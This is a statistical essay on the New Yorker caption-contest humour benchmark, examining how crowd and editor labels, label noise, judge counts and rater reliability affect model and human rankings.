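Later papers disagree about what counts as the right answer in Hessel and colleagues' ranking task, partly because the original paper describes the task in several ways. It introduces the task as identifying a winning caption, and later describes it as telling a finalist from a non-finalist and as recognising highly rated captions. The published ranking prompt for GPT-3 told the model to pick the joke that people had rated as funnier, and did not mention editors. A model following that instruction would predict the public's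 taste even on the editor pairs.

Vural and colleagues also call the answer that earns a reward in training the "crowd-preferred caption." If they trained on the standard mix of pairs, about 70% of those rewards were for agreeing with the editors, and their combined accuracy would also depend mostly on editor pairs.

The confusion matters more for *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to test a simulated crowd. Its platform gives a language model thousands of invented life stories and has it answer surveys as each person. On 49 caption contests, the simulated people's majority vote matched the label 59.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% when the model had only short demographic descriptions. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence of agreement with collective human judgement. They write that the labels come from large-scale crowd voting and, in an appendix,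 that the labels show which caption won the contest. If many of the 49 labels were editors' finalists, the test partly measured whether a simulated public agrees with a few magazine editors. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher score runs from 45% to 72%.

"Winner" is the wrong word for the right answer in most of the benchmark's pairs. Only one of the three finalists wins the readers' final vote, and the preferred captions in crowd pairs were not finalists. By the estimate above, the right answer won its contest in about a quarter of the pairs. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also refer to a winning caption in their ranking prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*. This error doesn't affect their findings, because they report results only for matching captions to cartoons and for explaining the jokes.

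Kazemi and colleagues don't tell models whose judgment counts. They ask which caption is "the funniest" and score the answer against the crowd's ranking. They were more careful with another task in the same benchmark, which asks whether a person's action caused an event. For that task, they told models to answer as most people would, and to reply "Ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. The caption question has neither instruction, so a model whose choices match the editors' has no indication that it should choose the crowd's favorite instead.

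## What a larger number of judges improves and what it leaves unchanged

The crowd label's most obvious advantage is its number of judges. Hundreds of readers rate each leading caption, while two editors choose the finalists. Extra judges reduce random error in a label, but they don't help if they come from the wrong group, and they help least when two captions are close.

### The three parts of a rating

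A simple model splits judge *j*'s rating of caption *i* into three parts:

$$x_{ij}=\mu_i+t_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average rating the caption would get if everyone in the group judged it, $t_{ij}$ is the judge's taste, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is momentary noise. Taste would lead a voter who dislikes puns to mark down a "card shark" joke today and again next month. Momentary noise comes from things like clicking the wrong button or being tired after fifty bad captions, and the voter would probably give a different rating next time.

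When *n* judges picked at random from the group each rate the caption once, their tastes and their momentary noise partly cancel out. The standard error, which is the typical distance between their average and the whole group's average, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings. Halving the error takes four times as many judges.

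Suppose a caption's ratings have a standard deviation σ of 0.7 on the contest's three-point scale. This is realistic for a good caption. If 35% of voters click "unfunny", 45% "somewhat funny" and 20% "funny", the standard deviation is about 0.73. Ratings of a poor caption vary less. With σ at 0.7, the standard error of the average rating is 0.024 for 821 ratings (typical for the top 5% of captions), 0.076 for 85 ratings (typical for the bottom half) and 0.40 for a panel of three.

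In most CrowdAcc pairs, the errors in the crowd's average ratings are small enough that chance is unlikely to decide which caption ranks higher. In the invented pair about the dragon at the dentist, the captions averaged 1.85 and 1.25. If they had 821 and 85 ratings, respectively, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.08. The gap of 0.60 is more than seven times as large, so chance almost certainly didn't decide which caption came out ahead.

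The order at the top is much less certain. The two highest-rated captions in contest 514 averaged 1.920 and 1.913. If each had 821 ratings, the standard error of the gap would be 0.035, five times the gap itself. Each caption would need about 80,000 ratings for the gap to be twice its standard error. The ratings can identify a group of very good captions, but often not the best one.

Zhang and colleagues allowed for this when they built pairs for training models. They required the two averages in a pair to differ by at least three times their combined standard deviation, and they define standard deviation as that of people's scores. Taken literally, this rule would reject almost every pair, because with a standard deviation of 0.7 the averages would have to differ by nearly 3 points on a scale that is only 2 points wide. They presumably used the standard errors of the averages, in which case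 a gap of about 0.24 would be enough for the dragon captions.

Three random readers would struggle even with an easy comparison, such as a top-ten caption against an average one. The ten best captions in a contest average 1.82 and the overall average is 1.21. With three readers, the standard error of that 0.61 gap would be about 0.57.

Editors are not random readers, and whether their personal tastes count as error depends on the benchmark's target. If the target is the view of expert humour editors in general, two editors are a tiny sample, so their quirks are error and their labels can be a poor estimate. If the target is what these two editors prefer, their tastes are part of the right answer and only their momentary noise is error, so the same labels can be a good record.

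### Asking the wrong group

The standard error measures how far a sample may be from the group it came from, but it leaves out any difference between that group and the audience a benchmark is supposed to represent.

Suppose a benchmark is meant to reflect the taste of the magazine's subscribers, but its online voters rate puns 0.1 points higher than subscribers would. The typical error in a pun's score combines this systematic difference, *b*, with the random error:

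$$\text{total error}=\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

| Online voters | Standard error | Total error when *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.404 | 0.416 |
| 85 | 0.076 | 0.126 |
| 821 | 0.024 | 0.103 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Beyond a few hundred online voters, almost all the remaining error comes from the difference between online voters and subscribers. A random sample of 49 subscribers would have a standard error of 0.1, making it as accurate as an unlimited number of these online voters. The difference matters for pairwise tests only because online voters are harsher on some captions than on others. Equal harshness on every caption would leave the order unchanged.

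Agreement among judges doesn't reveal this kind of error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares the error to that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its main AI example is a language model that judges pairs of answers and favours whichever comes first. Two such judges can agree because they share the bias. The remedy is to show each pair in both orders, so that a biased judge contradicts itself.

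The readers' final vote in the caption contest may have the same problem. If the caption listed first wins half the time, as one finalist estimated, recruiting more voters would only give a more precise measurement of that advantage. Showing the three captions to each voter in a random order would spread the advantage evenly among the captions.

A group's label can also differ from what most of its members chose. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Two included "approval", the only emotion that more than one person picked. The dataset kept any emotion picked by at least two people, so the comment's label is "approval", although three of the five had not chosen it.

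A language model trained on these consensus labels matched them better than 87% of the human annotators did. Each annotator's tags include their own taste, which the consensus mostly removes. The model had learned to predict the consensus, so its closer match doesn't show that it understood emotions better than people.

Suppose two captions' average ratings differ by 0.6, individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a reader's ratings of the two captions are independent. A typical reader who picks the caption they find funnier will agree with the crowd only about 73% of the time, even if the crowd label has no error. To do better, the reader has to guess what other people will like.

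### How wrong labels affect models' scores

Label noise, as explained earlier, pulls every score towards 50%. If random error has flipped a fifth of the labels, a model that picks the truly preferred caption in 85% of pairs scores only 0.71: 0.68 from pairs where it and the label are both right, and 0.03 from pairs where both are wrong. When a share *e* of the labels is flipped, the gap between two models with true accuracies *a* and *b* becomes

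$$\text{observed gap}=(1-2e)(a-b)$$

Flipping a fifth of the labels shrinks every measured gap between models to 60% of its true size. Random error in the gap falls with the square root of the number of test items, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.8 times as many items (1/0.6²).

For example, suppose two models have a true gap of five percentage points and choose different captions in 20% of pairs. The gap reaches twice its standard error at about 320 pairs if the labels are correct, and at about 885 if a fifth of them are flipped. On a test of 300 pairs, flipping a fifth of the labels raises the chance that the worse model comes out ahead from about 3% to about 12%.

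If *e* is below one half, the models' expected order stays the same, so a reversal can come only from chance in a limited test or from label errors that are related to the items. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform, symmetric noise, which is equally likely to affect any label, guarantees that the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. In one of its experiments, where 42% of labels were wrong and the errors were asymmetric, the version of a model that scored best on those labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available.

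Preference labels are probably wrong more often for close pairs, which are harder to label. The next table shows how often a majority vote gives the wrong label when the judges are an independent random sample of the group.

| Judges per pair | Wrong labels if 70% of the group prefers one caption | Wrong labels if 55% does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 22% | 43% |
| 11 | 8% | 37% |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 16% |

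Eleven judges would almost always get the clearer pair right, but they would still get the closer pair wrong more than a third of the time. As more judges are added, most of the remaining errors are therefore in the close pairs.

Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models when they are more common in close pairs than in clear ones. Suppose half the pairs in a test are clear, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are close, with 40% wrong. Model A picks the truly preferred caption in 90% of clear pairs and 75% of close ones, an average of 82.5%. Model B does so in 95% and 65%, an average of 80%. Their expected scores on the noisy labels are 70.5% for A and 71.75% for B. The less accurate model scores higher because its advantage is on clear pairs, where most labels are right, while A's advantage on close pairs adds little to its score because so many of those labels are wrong.

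Noise alone probably doesn't explain why people lead on crowd pairs and models lead on editor pairs, but the earlier calculation for this assumed that noise is uniform across pairs. The conclusion would be weaker if the editors' random errors were concentrated in pairs that people judge especially well, but nobody has measured whether they are.

### Agreement and reliability

Researchers often check a label by measuring how much its judges agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two voters each click "unfunny" on 90% of captions at random, they will agree on 82% of them without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

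$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two careless voters would have a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 90% of captions instead, kappa would be 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. In a pairwise test with the captions in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and Fleiss's kappa extends this to any number of judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also allows for missing ratings and can count "unfunny" against "somewhat funny" as a smaller disagreement than "unfunny" against "funny". It is the most suitable of the three for the caption ratings because each voter sees only a few of the thousands of captions.

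Individuals can disagree a great deal and still produce a dependable average. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If ρ is the reliability of one judge's ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* judges:

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the captions' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 and individual ratings of a caption again have a standard deviation of 0.7. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.49), or about 0.08. Averaging the ratings of three judges raises it to 0.20, 85 judges to 0.87, and 821 judges to 0.99, so most of the improvement comes from the first 85 ratings.

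But reliability also depends on how much the captions' true averages differ. Among the hundred best captions, those averages might have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The reliability would then be 0.81 with 821 ratings and 0.30 with 85. Editors choose finalists mostly from this group, so part of their disagreement with the crowd's order may come from random error in the crowd's scores.

Nobody can calculate these statistics for the published editor label because the magazine doesn't print each editor's choices. The ratings that about 40 editors gave under the old procedure would have provided the data.

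### More items or more judges per item

A benchmark designer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting labels for more items and collecting more judgements of each item. If the aim is to find out which of two models agrees more often with the majority, the formulas above favour more items. With *K* judges per item and a resulting error rate of $e_K$, the total number of judgements needed is proportional to

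$$\frac{K}{(1-2e_K)^2}$$

When 70% of the group prefers one caption in each pair, using three judges per pair requires about 1.5 times as many judgements in total as using one judge per pair to achieve the same result, and using eleven requires about 2.5 times as many. Extra judges improve each label, but judging new pairs would achieve more with the same effort.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice with a simulator fitted to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and job-related tweets. The simulator generates answers for people and for two models. Model A's answers are drawn from the same distribution as the people's, and model B's from that distribution with random noise mixed in, so A is better by design. The researchers tried total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item, and looked for the smallest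 budget at which a significance test could detect A's advantage.

Accuracy, one of several measures used to score the models, compares a model's most common answer with the people's most common answer. Total variation compares the full spread of answers by adding up the differences in each answer's share. Of the two, only total variation reflects the difference between a caption that 51% of people find funny and one that 90% find funny.

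| Ratings used | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

These results are for a model B with 30% noise. With accuracy as the metric, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. The exception had twelve possible answers, and a single rating is weaker evidence of which of twelve answers is most common than of which of two is more common. Total variation always needed at least 40 raters per item.

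Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That advice suits benchmarks meant to capture the range of opinion. For agreement with a majority vote, they too recommend spending the money on more items rather than more raters.

The small budgets for total variation may also be too small for real models. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items were enough because the simulator mixes the same proportion of noise into model B's answers on every item. A real model may be good at puns and bad at wordless visual jokes, and eight cartoons would be too few to judge it well. Pandita and colleagues say they tried only one kind of noise and did not check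 their recommendations by collecting new data.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, using actual human ratings, that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases in which collecting as many as 100 ratings per item made comparisons more reproducible for the same total budget.

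The caption contest has many ratings but few new cartoons. A designer can make many pairs from one contest, but they all depend on the same drawing, and a model that misunderstands it may get most of them wrong. Testing models on another hundred contests would therefore probably improve the model ranking more than collecting another hundred thousand ratings of old captions.

### Votes by the same person

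All these calculations treat each rating as if it came from a different person. When one person rates the same caption repeatedly, momentary noise averages out but the person's taste does not. If *n* people each give *m* ratings, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nm}}$$

Suppose taste and momentary noise each account for half the variance in ratings, which have a standard deviation of 0.7. If 821 ratings come from 821 people, the standard error is 0.024. If they come from 82 people who each rated the caption about ten times, it is 0.057, about the same as if 150 people had each rated it once. The contest's public data don't identify returning voters, so they can't be used to determine how often people rate the same caption more than once.

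One person's ratings of different captions are also related. A voter who hates puns will mark down every pun they see, so a handful of such voters can push many labels in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by drawing repeated samples from real ratings. Their toxicity data contains 107,620 comments in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch.

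When the researchers drew raters separately for each comment, they needed 500 ratings to detect that one simulated model was more accurate than another. When they kept the batches together, as in the original data collection, they needed 2,500. For a measure of the average difference between two sets of answers, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000. These numbers depend on the data and on how much worse the second model was, but in both cases ignoring repeat raters made the evidence look stronger than it was.

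### When several judges must agree

In a journalism study by Spangher and colleagues, the definition of the label mattered as much as the number of judges. They trained models to predict which press releases news outlets would cover, using 17 outlets. They first counted a release as newsworthy if at least one outlet had covered it, which gave 32,789 newsworthy releases. Their model's AUC was 0.584 under this definition and rose to 0.705 when they required coverage by three outlets.

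They concluded that coverage by a single outlet was mostly noise. Of the covered releases, 88% appeared in only one outlet, often because that outlet republished news wire material or because one editor took an interest. Requiring three outlets removes most of this noise, much as requiring several votes removes the effect of one careless voter.

But only 1,478 releases passed the stricter rule, and they are probably bigger stories than the rest, which makes them easier to recognise even if the original labels contained no errors. The published ratios of covered to uncovered releases also suggest that the comparison group changed. The ratio of 1 to 17 at a threshold of two outlets fits a group that includes releases covered once, while the ratio of 1 to 27 at a threshold of three fits a group of only uncovered releases. If so, the researchers removed the borderline cases from the test, which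 would raise the score by itself.

Part of the increase may also come from how they split the data. In one place they say all these figures come from tests in which no company had releases in both the training and test data, so a model couldn't benefit from recognising a company. Elsewhere they say that 0.705 came from a test without this safeguard, and they report 0.679 for a test with it.

Noise alone could explain the rise from 0.584 to 0.679 only if slightly more than half of the releases covered by at least one outlet were indistinguishable from releases that nobody covered. This is possible, given how many had only one outlet, but some of those releases may have been moderately newsworthy. The threshold also affected a main finding of the study. With a threshold of one outlet, written criteria and simple automatic checks did nearly as well as the full model, and Spangher and colleagues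 saw no gap between them. With a threshold of three, the full model was clearly ahead.

Caption benchmark designers face the same choice when they set a cut-off for the crowd label. Comparing the ten highest-rated captions with much weaker ones produces labels that a new set of voters would rarely overturn, but it tests only the ability to recognise large differences in quality.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

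Even tens of thousands of votes can leave the top of a ranking undecided. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leading model on several leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

These leaderboards turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

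$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Removing every possible group of votes in turn would take far too long. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to check that the order had changed.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes.

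Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because of its expert judges and its questions, but their other results make the experts look less important. When a language model judged the MT-bench answers instead, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. On every crowd leaderboard in the study, 0.3% or less was enough. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leaders may be further apart.

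The researchers ran the same check on professional basketball results, where the score rather than taste decides the winner. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. A ranking can evidently be fragile even without careless or biased voters if the two leaders are almost equal. The researchers also searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect.

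More votes would help separate two models when voters really prefer one to the other, but the number required grows rapidly as that preference gets weaker. The GPT-4 version that moved up to first place had already been in more comparisons than any other model on the leaderboard.

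## How models rank under each label in the caption contest

In the results that Hessel and colleagues published in 2023, a different model came first under each label.

| Test-taker | CrowdAcc | NYAcc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on the contest | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4, shown five solved examples | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Three people | 83.7% | 64.6% |

GPT-4 scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-3 when the crowd's favourites counted as the right answers, but 1.6 points lower when the editors' finalists did. People ranked first under the crowd label and last under the editor label.

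A single combined score would not have shown any of this. If about 70% of the pairs have an editor label, as estimated earlier, people would score about 70.1% overall, GPT-4 69.7% and GPT-3 68.4%.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The standard error of an accuracy score *a* on *n* independent pairs is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The benchmark has roughly 750 crowd pairs and 1,860 editor pairs. Each model answered all of them, because Hessel and colleagues split the contests into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The three people gave about 300 ranking answers in total. If these were split in the same proportions, about 85 were on crowd pairs and 210 on editor pairs.

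| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | More than two standard errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over GPT-4, crowd pairs | 10.4 | 4.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4 over GPT-3, crowd pairs | 8.5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| GPT-3 over GPT-4, editor pairs | 1.6 | 1.5 | No |
| GPT-3 over people, editor pairs | 5.2 | 3.5 | No |
| People on crowd pairs over people on editor pairs | 19.1 | 5.2 | Yes |

There is no clear leader on the editors' picks. GPT-3's lead over GPT-4 is about the size of its standard error, and its lead over people is only one and a half times as large. The popular interpretation that models had overtaken people at predicting the editors' picks is based on GPT-3's lead over people.

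The label still mattered, because GPT-4's position relative to GPT-3 shifted by 10.1 points between the two kinds of pair, with a standard error of about 2.8. A shift that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is unclear which model was better on editor pairs.

The true standard errors are probably somewhat larger than these. Hessel and colleagues found that the models' errors on a separate task, matching captions to cartoons, clustered by contest, and the ranking errors may do the same. That would most weaken the evidence for the human lead over GPT-4 on crowd pairs, which is closest to the threshold. The counts are also estimates. AI2, the research institute whose staff curated the released data, describes the jokes as a mix of highly rated reader entries and captions the magazine published, so a researcher could count each kind exactly and compare the models pair by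 pair.

More importantly, the calculation accounts only for chance in which pairs were selected. It treats the three test-takers as representative of people in general, though two of them co-wrote the study.

### Fine-tuning helped mostly on editor pairs

Hessel and colleagues did not test GPT-3 and GPT-4 on equal terms. They fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on thousands of contest questions with the answers supplied. OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-4, so they gave it only five solved examples in its prompt.

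This difference matters because all seven fine-tuned models scored higher on editor pairs (NYAcc) than on crowd pairs (CrowdAcc), by 3.0 to 9.9 points. In the seven tests without fine-tuning, NYAcc ranged from 5.1 points below CrowdAcc to 2.6 points above it.

CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, gives the clearest comparison of the two labels. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on crowd pairs (CrowdAcc) from 55.8% to 57.0% and on editor pairs (NYAcc) from 56.8% to 66.9%. Among the seven fine-tuned models and GPT-4, CLIP ranked last on crowd pairs and third on editor pairs. The other models ranked in nearly the same order under both labels.

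GPT-3 shows a similar pattern. A closely related version given five solved examples scored 55.1% on crowd pairs and 54.8% on editor pairs, so fine-tuning appears to have added about 10 points to the crowd score and 15 to the editor score.

Like the caption-only model, the fine-tuned models were trained on more editor pairs than crowd pairs, and may have learned either the editors' taste or cues in wording and formatting. Either way, the change of leader in 2023 is partly due to which model had been trained on past finalists. A fine-tuned GPT-4 might have led under both labels.

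### Paid workers, voters and an editor

People outside the project typically score lower than the three people who got 83.7% on crowd pairs. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested workers from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The workers matched the contest crowd's ranking in about 61% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also asked judges which of two groups of ten captions was funnier. Workers agreed with the crowd's ranking about 58% of the time, while a former New Yorker cartoon editor agreed 94% of the time.

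The 94% looks enormous beside the workers' 61% on single pairs, but comparing groups should be easier, because misjudgements of individual captions partly cancel out. Suppose that a judge's errors on different captions are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the groups and the pairs come from the same ranks. A judge who is right in a share *p* of single pairs will then be right in this share of group comparisons:

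$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{10}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. An editor who scores 94% on groups would score about 69% on single pairs. The workers scored 61% on pairs, which predicts about 81% on groups, but they scored only 58%.

So the workers gained nothing from seeing ten captions at a time. They may have skimmed, since each comparison meant reading twenty jokes. Or their errors may have been correlated. If workers consistently miss allusions or dislike understatement, they will underrate ten captions in that style as much as one, and averaging won't help.

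The second explanation would change what "crowd" means in this benchmark, because the label would record the taste of an audience that the editors helped to form. The contest's voters judged jokes more like the magazine's former editor than like the paid workers, even though the workers were also members of the public. This is presumably because people who visit a caption-rating page for fun already like this kind of joke, and many have spent years reading the captions that editors chose.

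That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on one editor. An experienced editor may also be good at predicting what an audience will like, even if he doesn't share its taste. Inattentive workers also wouldn't agree with anyone.

A later group of volunteers did no better than the paid workers. Vural and colleagues tested 21 graduate students from their own research group in Turkey, who matched the crowd in 54.7% of pairs with a wide gap in rank and 52.3% of pairs with a narrow one. As volunteers, the students had no financial reason to rush, but they may have struggled with American cultural references.

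These groups judged different pairs, which may not have been equally hard. Still, human agreement with the crowd label has ranged from about 52% to 84%, so whether a model has "reached human level" on this label depends heavily on which humans a researcher compares it with.

### Training a model on the crowd's ranking

Zhou and colleagues tried to close the gap between models and human experts on the crowd label. They split the task into three problems: seeing what is in the cartoon, getting the joke, and knowing what the audience likes.

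For the first, they checked GPT-4o's descriptions of 379 cartoons and found errors in 23.5% of them. In one, GPT-4o described a snake swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle facing a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on wide-gap pairs from 70% to 73%.

For the second, they gave GPT-4o an explanation of each caption. Explanations written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 76%, while its own explanations lowered it to 71%. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, so GPT-4o usually had a sound explanation but still chose the crowd's favourite only about three times in four.

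The third problem was the hardest. Zhou and colleagues first tried persona prompts, which tell a model which character to play. Their eleven personas included a lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York, a computer science student who entered the contest every week, and Bob Mankoff. GPT-4o scored between 70.2% and 76.5% with a persona and 73.5% without one. Most of these scores come from 200 pairs and so have a standard error of about three points.

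The personas had larger effects on other models, but did not consistently help. Google's Gemini 2.0 rose from 47% to as much as 61.5%, while every persona lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, from 70% to between 58% and 67%.

GPT-4o scored 71.3% when Zhou and colleagues told it to judge as New Yorker audiences would, and 70.2% when they told it to judge as New Yorker editors would. GPT-4o may have been unable to tell the two tastes apart, or the tastes may hardly differ on pairs with such a wide gap in rank. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it scored both personas against the crowd.

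Fine-tuning worked much better. Zhou and colleagues formed 20 caption pairs from each of 279 contests, half with a wide gap in rank and half with a narrow one. They trained GPT-4o on these 5,580 pairs to pick the caption the crowd ranked higher, and tested it on 100 other contests.

| GPT-4o, published version | Wide gap in rank | Narrow gap in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 71.3% | 56.2% |
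| Fine-tuned, without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |

The headline rise from 67% to 84.7% is measured against earlier benchmark results. Compared with careful prompting of the same model, fine-tuning with explanations added 13.4 points on wide-gap pairs and 6.8 on narrow-gap pairs. Zhou and colleagues reported 82.4% on wide-gap pairs in the first version of the paper, against 67.3% for prompting, so both scores rose before publication.

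Each of these scores has a standard error of about one and a half points or less, so the gains are real. However, Zhou and colleagues did not report testing the model on the captions without the cartoons, so part of the gain could come from wording that highly rated captions share.

General progress in AI models had helped little by 2025. With the same prompting aids, o1 scored 69.0% on wide-gap pairs, GPT-4.1 67.5%, o3 67.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%. None of these models beat GPT-4o, which was older than all of them. These results describe the models of early and mid-2025 and are a poor guide to the abilities of frontier models in late 2026.

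### Whether the gain carries over to editors' picks

Every training and test pair came from the crowd's ranking, so Zhou and colleagues never tested the fine-tuned model on the editors' choices. Its 84.7% score measures agreement with the crowd and can't be compared with GPT-3's 69.8% on NYAcc.

The model would probably be fairly good at telling a recent finalist from an average entry, since editors in recent years usually chose from captions the crowd had already rated highly. It is harder to guess how well it would tell a finalist from a caption that the crowd liked equally well but the editors passed over. All 379 contests have printed finalists, so the experiment would be easy to run.

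Vural and colleagues came closest to running the reverse experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read images, on podcasts, commentary and books about cartoon captions, then on step-by-step analyses of contest jokes. Finally, they rewarded it for choosing the right caption. They tested it on 385 of the 2023 ranking pairs, which mix the two labels, and on 350 pairs with wide gaps in crowd rank and 350 with narrow gaps.

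| Test-taker | 2023 pairs, both labels | Wide gap in crowd rank | Narrow gap in crowd rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B before training | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| The same model after training | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| 21 graduate students | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Training added 20.5 points on the 2023 pairs, 8.9 on the wide-gap pairs and almost nothing on the narrow-gap pairs. The trained model beat o3 by 13 points on the first test and lost to it by 6.5 on the second.

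The training pairs are a more likely cause of this than difficulty alone. They resembled the 2023 test, in which most right answers are probably editors' finalists, so what the model learned from them was probably only partly useful for predicting the crowd's votes. If the wide-gap pairs were simply harder, o3's score should have fallen too, but it rose.

The evidence for the 13-point lead is stronger than the evidence for the 6.5-point deficit. The lead is about four standard errors, while the deficit is less than two. The pairs behind the deficit also come from only 35 cartoons, so misreading a few drawings could have caused much of it.

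### Five experts and one expert

Zhou and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with five contest experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. The experts judged pairs from 50 contests. Their majority vote agreed with the crowd on 84.0% of wide-gap pairs and 66.0% of narrow-gap pairs, compared with averages of 78.0% and 61.6% for individual experts.

The fine-tuned model's 84.7% is therefore about the same as the experts' majority vote. Its lead over the average expert is less certain than the published standard errors indicate. Zhou and colleagues give a standard error of 2.6 points for the experts' average, which would be right for 250 independent answers. But the five experts judged the same 50 pairs and often made the same choices. Adjusting for their published rate of agreement raises the standard error to about 4.0, which makes the model's 6.7-point lead about 1.6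 standard errors.

Mankoff had the highest score of the five experts, 85.3%. That score is impossible on 50 pairs but matches 128 correct answers out of 150, so he probably judged more pairs than the others. A table caption in the first version of the paper claimed that the model outperformed the best expert, although the model scored 82.4% in that table. The published version claims only that the model outperformed several of the experts.

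The comparison was also uneven in two ways. The experts saw the crowd's top caption against the one ranked 1,000th, while the model's pairs drew on the whole top ten, so the experts' questions were probably a little easier. The second difference favored the model, because Zhou and colleagues trained it to predict the crowd's preference but asked the experts which caption was funniest. An expert who knew the crowd would love a pun but found it tired would be marked wrong for choosing the other caption.

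We can roughly check whether the experts shared a taste of their own by comparing how often they agreed with each other and with the crowd. If they were ordinary members of the crowd, each should agree with the crowd's majority at least as often as with another expert, because a majority preference is easier to match than one person's. This holds on wide-gap pairs, where they agreed with the crowd 78.0% of the time and with each other 77.3%. On narrow-gap pairs, they agreed with each other 67.7% of the time and with the crowd only 61.6%. The experts may therefore share a taste when captions are similar in quality, but a six-point difference on 50 pairs could easily be chance, and noise in the crowd's ranking would also produce such a difference.

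The one expert Vural and colleagues tested did far worse on the crowd-ranked pairs than on the 2023 pairs, which seems to support a different conclusion.

Sample size is the first reason for doubt. Vural and colleagues write that their human study had 15 questions per task, but also that the expert completed the same items as the models, which would mean hundreds. The scores fit the smaller number well, since 60% and 40% are exactly 9 and 6 out of 15. On 15 questions, the 95% confidence intervals would be:

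| Test | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pairs | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Wide gap in crowd rank | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| Narrow gap in crowd rank | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |

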